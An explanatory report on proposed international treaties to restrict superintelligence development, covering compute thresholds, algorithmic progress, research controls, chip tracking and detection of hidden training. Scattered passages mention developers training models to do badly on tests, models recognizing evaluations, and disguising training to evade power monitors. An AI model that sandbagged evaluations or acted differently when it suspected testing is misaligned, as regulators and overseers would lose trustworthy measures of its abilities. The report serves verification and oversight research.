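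*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would instead create an International Superintelligence Agency answerable to a conference of all the parties. The draft is on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which accompanies a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. The agency's executive council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected with regard to geography. The training limits are the same as in the US-China version, so a government could favor MIRI's restrictions and still object to letting two countries run them.

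Many governments would probably object to the US-China council, because an ASI built in California or Hangzhou would also endanger people in Nairobi, and Kenya would have little say in the council. The two big powers also could not control the supply of advanced AI chips by themselves, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Taiwan would be a problem for a universal treaty as well, because it is not a member of the United Nations.

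Days after the Red Lines call, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United States might find a council on which it had a veto easier to accept than a global agency. Starting with such a council also seems more workable, since a treaty with 150 parties would achieve little without the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers. But as chips and know-how spread, more countries could develop superintelligent AI outside a US-China arrangement, and the case for giving them seats would grow stronger.

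### Computation or capabilities

Drafters fear capability but regulate computation. They do this mainly because a government can estimate how much computation a training run will need before it starts, but usually can't tell what the model will be able to do until it exists.

If the company in the example found a better training method, it might get the same abilities from a run small enough to stay under the cap. Finke points out that a limit on computation would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models. To address this, the 2023 treaty would require regular reviews of its thresholds and separately ban AGI and ASI. MIRI's draft would restrict the research itself, so it would be harder to evade but also much more intrusive.

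Capability limits target dangerous abilities directly. Finke's examples are AI that can, without human help, replicate itself, carry out serious cyberattacks or do a large share of today's intellectual work. Such a limit would not need tightening every time training became more efficient. But nobody has yet defined these capabilities well enough to stop a determined company from getting around the limit. A developer might train a model to do badly on the official test, or split the forbidden ability between two models.

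Some red lines instead concern what a system does when people use it. These are easy to explain and wouldn't restrict harmless large models. But they would require developers to guarantee that a model will never do something forbidden, even when asked, and developers can't yet do that. Governments can punish people who use AI for a forbidden purpose, such as mass surveillance, but punishing users works less well against a system that has escaped their control.

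The *Tentative Draft* uses a legal presumption to combine the approaches. It defines ASI as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. It then treats any unauthorized development above its training limits as an attempt to build ASI, so prosecutors would only have to prove how much computation a developer used. A company with a large but harmless project would break the same rule unless the council had voted beforehand to grant it an exception.

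### How the restriction would end

Someone would have to judge whether the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence had been met. Scientists could reach a broad consensus while a respected minority still expected catastrophe. "Public buy-in" could mean a vote in every country or a favorable poll in one. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement, 64 percent of respondents thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Hardin reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to come from the 5 percent who supported today's unregulated development, but people can reject the status quo without opposing a race.

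Scher and colleagues suggest more demanding tests, including years of success at solving alignment problems and strong controls on misuse. They think a halt could last decades, and that a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially but might be too short.

Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none set specific criteria for ending the treaty. The obvious criteria for ending an AI treaty all have weaknesses. A fixed date is easy to verify but is unrelated to whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the time preparing to resume. A period without AI accidents would show little about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to prolong the treaty could cause an accident. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but governments would be reluctant to let it decide for them.

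Finke's proposal would limit training for five years while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This postpones the hardest question until people know more, but it may reward delay, because a state that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension.

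States could also leave early. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builder has taken to put up a frontier data center, so that parties could respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, during which the other parties could act to remove the departing state's means of building ASI. A shorter period lets a government respond sooner to countries outside the treaty, but gives it less time to stop a partner that has decided to race to build ASI.

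## Limits on training and research

Scher and colleagues propose limiting training computation as a proxy for capability, because a developer can calculate the amount before a run starts. Until recently it was a good proxy, since models trained with more computation were usually more capable. A large run is also hard to hide, because it takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips.

### The numbers in the MIRI draft

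The MIRI draft lets anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance and give inspectors access to the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, except for specialized uses.

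The draft sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of a model after its initial run. It treats any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could not recall downloaded copies, so the draft tries to limit how much people can improve them.

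Miotti's 2023 draft also sets the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but would regulate everything above 10²¹. It defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that most of its work didn't count. The MIRI draft rules out this argument by counting every operation at least once, whatever its precision.

### How large a model fits under the limit

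A rule of thumb turns these limits into models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 240 billion tokens, therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 10²² FLOP,

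which is where monitoring begins. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, takes a hundred times as much computation:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

The rule also works for real models. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but the rule counts only the 37 billion it uses on any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the figure Scher and colleagues cite.

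| Model | Training FLOP, roughly | A new run of that size under the MIRI draft |
|---|---:|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Allowed with approval |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | Banned |

Scher and colleagues chose a training limit slightly below the level of good 2025 models to leave a margin for error. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

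The thresholds also fit the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents on unmonitored hardware. Running efficiently at 8-bit precision, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A hobbyist could therefore train a small model without telling anyone, but secretly training a forbidden one on the same hardware would take a long time.

### How better methods erode a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will fit under a 10²⁴ limit after

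2 ÷ log₁₀ *r* years.

A threefold fall each year gives about 4.2 years, and a tenfold fall gives two.

Estimates of *r* vary widely. Scher and colleagues use three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of three to four, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found values between two and six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, gives a central estimate of six, with a range of 1 to 50. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the figure could be ten or more, and changing the statistical assumptions can move some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

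*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) gives a newer and much lower figure of 1.6. This figure covers only the gains from better algorithms, with the data and model size held fixed. A developer under a treaty could still choose better data and a better model size, and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the progress. Six is therefore a more sensible planning figure than 1.6, although the uncertainty is large.

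MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Developers who are catching up progress faster than those at the frontier, partly because they can copy methods that others had to discover. This matters for a treaty that leaves strong models in use, because a developer could use them to help train a smaller model.

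| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until a 10²⁶ ability fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gundlach, algorithms only | 1.6× | 9.8 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, higher possibility | 10× | 2.0 |
| MIRI, followers catching up | 60× | 1.1 |

These figures don't measure how fast AI gets cheaper to use, because prices also fall when chips improve, companies compete and engineers find faster ways to run a finished model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* bases one of its estimates on prices, but it removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware to reach a factor of three.

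Algorithmic progress might also slow under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, found that some of the most important improvements help large runs far more than small ones. An earlier study had put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but in runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain could be as little as 20-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that much of the apparent progress depended on training runs getting larger. This is good news for a treaty, but it is unclear how good, because the MIRI limit is a hundred million times larger than those small runs.

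A cap would still stop growth in the amount of computation used for training. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that computation for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that is equivalent to about 30 times as much computation each year. Under a cap, only the sixfold gain would remain.

### What the newest models reveal about limits

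Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that this total includes post-training and called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking computation. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most", so its largest models may have used more.

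At the efficiency of the 16 chips in the earlier example, a 100-day training run would take about 12,000 H100s for 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,200 for 10²⁵, and about 120 for 10²⁴. Each improvement in efficiency lets a developer work in a smaller building, which inspectors would find harder to spot.

California's and New York's safety laws use 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models, which could exclude some of the strongest models of 2026. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this might affect Anthropic more than its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. A treaty that began at 10²⁶ would have missed the 2026 models below that level, while the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ would probably have stopped most of them.

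Governments could keep lowering the limit. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body lower it immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto approval. Miotti's draft has the parties review the limit at least once a year. Under either draft, a government whose companies had just found a better method would have a reason to resist a lower limit.

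Lowering the limit would also bring inspectors closer to monitoring ordinary computers. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the number of chips that people may own without monitoring would have to fall from 16 to five after one year and to one after two and a half. With sixfold improvement, it would have to reach one after a year and a half. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as training.

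### Post-training and thinking time

A developer can also make an old model much better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 followed a similar pattern, taking less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

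The MIRI draft sensibly counts reinforcement learning as training. But its limit of 10²³ FLOP still leaves a good deal of room, enough to train an old model with 70 billion parameters on about 240 billion more tokens. The definitions also leave unclear whether several runs on the same model count as one, so a developer might try to split a large run into smaller ones. Each run above 10²² FLOP would need approval, which inspectors could refuse, but the treaty would be stronger if it limited the total compute of all runs on the same model.

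Using one model to generate training data for another is harder to classify. If a company has a powerful old model produce millions of worked solutions and then trains a small model on them, that training run may account for only a fraction of the computation behind the small model's abilities. Generating the solutions is inference, which the draft doesn't clearly count.

A finished model can also do better if it spends more computation on each question. "Reasoning" models such as o3 do this by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that, on some tests, these models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

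Training thresholds don't limit the computation used to run a model after training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could generate some 7 trillion tokens before running it had taken as much computation as training it. A company with enough chips could use ten or a hundred times that much. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a major discovery about using computation after training would threaten their proposed agreement, possibly with little warning.

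### Limits on what a model can do

Since the link between computation and ability is loosening, some developers want to measure ability more directly. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Companies would agree on limits and not cross each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as more computation, so a limit on it would not erode the way a limit on computation would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thought loss was a much better measure than computation alone for this reason.

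Kaplan replied that loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article in 机器之心, gives GPT-4.5 a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137. The stronger o3 scored 149 but had a worse loss of 0.902. A rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Kaplan also worried that developers could easily make the loss look worse, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining. This wouldn't harm the product, since customers never see the loss. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to put more reinforcement learning into smaller models, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests of four related models, the smallest scored 3.19 for misaligned behavior and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan called this evidence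 preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most likely to suspect it was being tested.

Testing the finished model would capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that a company would also find it harder to fake a low score, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors. But a secret military laboratory has no customers, so it could hide its model's abilities without losing sales.

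Models may also make the tests less reliable by recognizing them. A study in METR's *Notes* used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a scenario looked fake. An inspector testing whether a model would copy itself without permission might learn only how it behaves when it recognizes the test.

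Kaplan would combine loss, as an early warning, with capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would have access to unreleased models. A treaty could use these measures as conditions for continuing an approved run, and the MIRI draft already allows inspectors to pause one. The measures don't replace a limit on computation, because a test can find a dangerous ability only after a model has it.

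### Research the treaty would restrict

The MIRI draft is therefore designed to slow the improvements themselves. It restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, and on ways to spread training across many small sites or otherwise evade the thresholds. It also restricts work on designing and manufacturing better AI chips. The restrictions extend to approaches other than today's machine learning, since one of them might need far less computation. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted.

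A Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, would sort restricted work into two groups. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and let the division review it. "Prohibited" research would be illegal, and nobody could fund, host, teach or publish it. The division could move the boundary as the field changed, subject to the same American and Chinese vetoes as the training limits.

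A domestic agency in each country would explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and take reports from anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might even explore treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity.

To check on each other, the United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research or now do work close to it. A researcher's own government could attend the interview. The two countries would also track where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The version of the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies assigns these tasks to an international agency and also lets it monitor the researchers' "whereabouts".

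Interviews are more practical than they may sound, given the number of people involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Interviewing all 5,000 once a year would take 20 interviews each working day. Extending the interviews to the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take 280 a day, and many of those people would have nothing to report.

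Interviews are less useful if a government has told its scientists to lie. The draft then relies on whistleblowers. It forbids retaliation against them, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and offers asylum to them and their families. Including families matters because a scientist who could leave an authoritarian country might otherwise still be afraid to speak.

The approved list of training techniques would also help enforce the limits on research. If inspectors reviewing a training run found an unfamiliar method, they would have evidence of forbidden research. A developer with a secret improvement could use it only in an unmonitored or secret run, which would make the improvement less useful.

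Scher and colleagues concede that small projects are the draft's weak point. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, half the number the draft would let them keep without monitoring. METR (2026) notes that Muon, a training method developed in the contest, was later used in large Chinese models, including Kimi K2. In a later analysis, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 percent improvement in the contest costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor, which is too little for an inspector to notice in a company's accounts.

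### Secret from birth

The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel secret by default, wherever it came from. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as it exists, even if a physicist works out a bomb design without seeing a classified document.

It is unsettled whether the US Constitution allows a ban on publishing AI research. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the Supreme Court never ruled. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question and affect far more scientists.

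The comparison also makes the AI proposal look more workable than it is. In 1946 the US government already employed most of the people who knew how to build a bomb, and anyone else would still have needed uranium or plutonium. Much of modern AI is in published papers and free software. The government's attempt to control cryptography may be a better comparison. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, but a free encryption program called PGP had spread abroad by 1991.

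A law could still slow research that it can't completely stop. Most scientists want a legal job, a salary and colleagues, so Scher et al. would begin with limits on funding and publication. Researchers have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Most of their field could carry on, however, whereas many AI researchers would lose the central subject of their field.

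The boundaries of restricted research would be hard to draw. The draft restricts work that would "significantly increase" ability or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed, and specialists could argue at length about either phrase. Suppose a hospital laboratory finds a way to train its tumor-detection model with half the data. This is medical research if the method works only on scans, but if it also works on text, it could help someone train a general-purpose model under the limit. The laboratory may not know whether the method works on text until it tries.

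The same difficulty is more serious for alignment research. In 2017 researchers concerned with safety helped develop a way to train AI from people's judgments of its behavior. Companies later used it to make chatbots follow instructions, which helped turn language models into popular products. Under the MIRI draft, alignment research is expected to provide the grounds for eventually lifting the ban. If the division prohibited such work whenever it also made models more useful, the treaty could prevent the progress needed to lift the ban. Putting alignment research in the controlled group would be better, although reviewers would then have to read a lot of research and decide quickly.

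Someone who thinks ASI is unlikely, or far off, has a strong case against these limits. The harm to scientific freedom would be immediate, and governments could abuse the power to question scientists and follow their movements. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their reply depends on how quickly efficiency gains would erode a limit on training. If efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, that limit alone could hold for most of a decade, and much milder rules on research might be enough. If it improves sixfold or more a year, the limit would hold for less than three years.

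### When AI does the research

Scher and colleagues designed these checks for human researchers. They wrote in 2025 that existing AIs did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. By April 2026, AI agents had received credit for four recent records in the NanoGPT speedrun.

How much AI speeds up research is still uncertain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa of METR argued that this plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive. But code is easier to count than discoveries. METR wrote in July that many claims of faster algorithmic progress were credible, but that it was hard to tell how much faster it was. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs don't get much larger.

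An inspector cannot interview a thousand copies of a model or follow them to a new job. The copies' work also counts as inference, which the treaty allows. The company that runs them would still be breaking the law if the research were prohibited, but inspectors would have to know what the company was asking its models to do to prove it. AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but forbidden AI research would be harder to find because the requests would resemble ordinary programming.

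Some of this work could happen where no company would see it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and a downloaded model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Someone could therefore run a very large model on hardware the draft leaves unmonitored and use it to research better algorithms.

The agents would still need chips to test their ideas, and any test above 10²² FLOP would need approval. If *On the Origin* is right that many improvements show their value only in large runs, this would slow automated research considerably. But Muon is evidence that an idea from a small experiment can be useful in a large model. Coordination could also slow the research. In a report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of virtual researchers might be limited by how well they could divide up their work and combine the results.

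Companies are considering rules that a treaty could include. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a cooling-off period of some days in which a company would not use a newly trained model for research on AI capabilities. Evaluators could test the model during that time. In a treaty, the pause would have to last until inspectors approved the model and also cover models already in use, because limiting only new training would let existing models continue doing AI research.

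## Finding AI chips and checking how they are used

A limit on training works only if inspectors know where the chips are and what they are computing. Counting new chips as they leave the factory looks feasible now. Finding small clusters that already exist is much harder. Checking how chips are used depends partly on equipment that engineers have so far tested on one chip at a time.

### Counting new chips

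Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon discs called wafers, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML builds. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at about 90 percent. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips placed beside it. Two or three companies dominate the market for this memory. Scher (2025) estimated in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make the processors for all AI chips, but called the figure speculative.

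Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data center, and could check the count at each stage against the count at the next. A standard wafer fits roughly 60 processors the size of the one in an H100, and each finished H100 has five working stacks of memory. If a factory processed 1,000 wafers and reported 40,000 good processors, the packaging plant should receive 40,000 and use 200,000 memory stacks. Inspectors would also want to see the other roughly 20,000 processors destroyed, because the draft treats a broken chip as a working one until someone certifies its destruction.

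The factories that make AI chips also make phone chips, but inspectors could easily tell the two apart because AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. Phone chip production could therefore continue much as before.

Under the draft, members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but both the United States and China would have to approve a sale of chipmaking equipment. The draft is stricter about equipment because chips last only a few years, whereas a country could join the treaty, build factories and then leave with the means to make chips for many years. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or equipment to outsiders.

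China's own chip industry is the main gap in this plan. Counting chips at TSMC would miss processors designed and made in China. If China joined, it would have to admit inspectors to its chip factories, and the draft would halt production at any plant they couldn't monitor. If it stayed out, other governments would depend on export controls and intelligence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought tracking critical equipment such as lithography machines could probably prevent secret chip production for years, but they worried that highly capable AI might help someone find another way to make chips.

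### Finding the chips already in use

Millions of AI chips were in use by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central system for tracking them. The MIRI draft would give each government 120 days to register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip.

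Owners would keep their chips. A large data center could stay in place, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. The owner of a cluster with fewer than 1,000 chips would usually have to move it into a shared, monitored building and use it remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

Authorities would first compare what chip owners reported with the sales records of chipmakers and server companies such as Dell and Supermicro. A firm that had bought 500 chips but reported 300 would have to account for the rest. Authorities could also find other sites by interviewing the technicians who build and cool data centers.

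Electricity use can help inspectors find the largest sites. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A site like that needs heavy transmission lines, which satellites can see. Inspectors might also visit aluminum smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to make sure nobody has turned one into a data center. Electricity use is unlikely to reveal a small cluster, since sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

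Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centers. Few of the world's tens of thousands of data centers contain AI chips, and satellite pictures are unlikely to show which ones do. But sales records no longer show where a chip is once someone smuggles it. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. One percent of the lower estimate, or 1,000 chips, could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run in about 29 days.

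Even a thorough search could miss too many chips. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 5 million H100s and governments find 99 percent of them. The missing 50,000 could together reach the limit in about 14 hours. If governments found 99.99 percent, the missing 500 would need 58 days. As the world's stock grows, the same percentage error leaves more chips unaccounted for, which is a good reason to start a register well before a treaty takes effect. But the missing chips would be dangerous mainly if someone could use them together, and 50,000 in one place would draw 35 megawatts.

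### What sixteen chips can do

At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40 percent efficiency, the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored would perform, in a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds,

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Sixteen chips would therefore take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and 80 chips would take one year. The MIRI draft's figure of two years for 16 chips assumes 50 percent efficiency and 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's speed. The table gives both estimates alongside the draft's timetable for finding clusters of each size.

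| H100s | Power drawn by the chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, 16-bit at 40% | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, 8-bit at 50% | Authorities should find it by |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 80 | 56 kW | 1 year | 146 days | Year 2 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 290 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 3 days | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |

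Authorities would find clusters of most sizes at about the time they could finish a forbidden run, or shortly before. The plan has a gap for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. A hidden cluster of 80 chips could finish in 146 days, but the authorities might take two years to find it. The treaty text sets a deadline of 120 days for every cluster above 16 chips, which would close the gap if all owners obeyed. The appendix's estimates are probably more realistic for owners who disobey.

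A cluster within the 16-chip allowance is too slow for a large training run, but it could still exceed the draft's lower limits. By the slower estimate, it would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the point at which a run needs approval, and six months to reach 10²³ FLOP, the ceiling for retraining an older model. Small undeclared clusters are therefore more worrying as a way to improve existing models than as a way to build new ones.

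Several small clusters can also work together as a large one. Five groups of 16 chips have the capacity of 80 if their owners can train one model across all of them. This would be illegal under the draft, which counts chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, but inspectors would find it harder to detect than 80 chips in one room. Training across distant sites is inefficient because the chips must exchange so much data, but researchers are reducing that inefficiency. Scher and Thiergart warned that sites with about 5,000 chips each might eventually carry out a large training run together.

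A lower limit would help somewhat. In August 2025, Scher described a draft that set the limit at eight chips, the number in one ordinary H100 server, and the published version says the limit may have to return to eight. Halving the limit would double the time one cluster needs, but authorities would then have to find even smaller clusters.

### Telling training from inference

At registered sites, inspectors would have to check that chips were running existing models and not training new ones. One way is to limit the speed of the links between groups of chips. Suppose two groups are training a 70-billion-parameter model together. After each step they must exchange a correction for every parameter, or 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Over a one-gigabit-per-second link, the exchange takes about 19 minutes, while the step itself might take seconds. A group answering users' questions at 10,000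 tokens a second sends only about 40 kilobytes of text a second, which the same link can easily carry.

Scher and Thiergart thought governments could introduce such limits within a year, using existing network equipment and without reading anyone's code. The limits would hamper services that handle images and video, and better methods of distributed training could make them less effective. They also wouldn't restrict training inside a group, which in Scher and Thiergart's example has 128 chips. At 40 percent efficiency, 128 H100s would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴. Link limits would therefore work well against the largest runs, but the MIRI draft would need smaller groups or a second kind of check.

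A second check might be to measure the electric current a chip draws. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a chip closely related to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

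They then disguised training in four ways and tested software on each disguise after it had learned from the others. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 percent. Adding a rule to detect the moment when training updates the model raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a cheater would need more time or more chips.

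In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU doing permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different, a method that needs no examples of cheating. The software caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test model had 168 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3.

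The original recording has to cover every kind of permitted work and contain no training. Leaving out some kind of permitted work causes constant false alarms, which alert inspectors to the problem. But if an operator manages to include training in the recording, the system can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording closely and regularly test the system with work they know to be training.

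False alarms could also be a serious problem on a larger scale. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, a data center with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. This estimate is weak because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off many at once, but they would need to test this on a real cluster.

A meter on a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. During a large training run, the chips alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results, about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter that detects this rhythm. The meter identified at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise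 hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, this disguise required roughly two to four times as much computation to train an equally good model.

These results come from simulated power data in which the run used 90 percent of the data center's AI power. To enforce the MIRI limit, inspectors would have to notice much smaller runs, because 1 percent of the chips in a building with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Kimpson and colleagues also found that other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger the alarm.

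Nor can a current or power reading show whether inference is serving customers or doing forbidden AI research.

### Checking an operator's records

Inspectors could learn more if operators kept a record of everything their chips did. The inspectors would then repeat a random sample of the work on a computer that both sides trusted. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

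1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one record in a thousand is false. Checking 3,200 records at random then gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many records there are, so the method could work even for a very large data center.

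Showing that the records are complete is harder. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might truthfully report a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is five times the MIRI limit for a whole training run. To rule out a second, secret run, inspectors would need a good estimate of how much repetition is normal. Repeating an AI calculation also doesn't always give exactly the same answer, which makes a false record harder to recognize.

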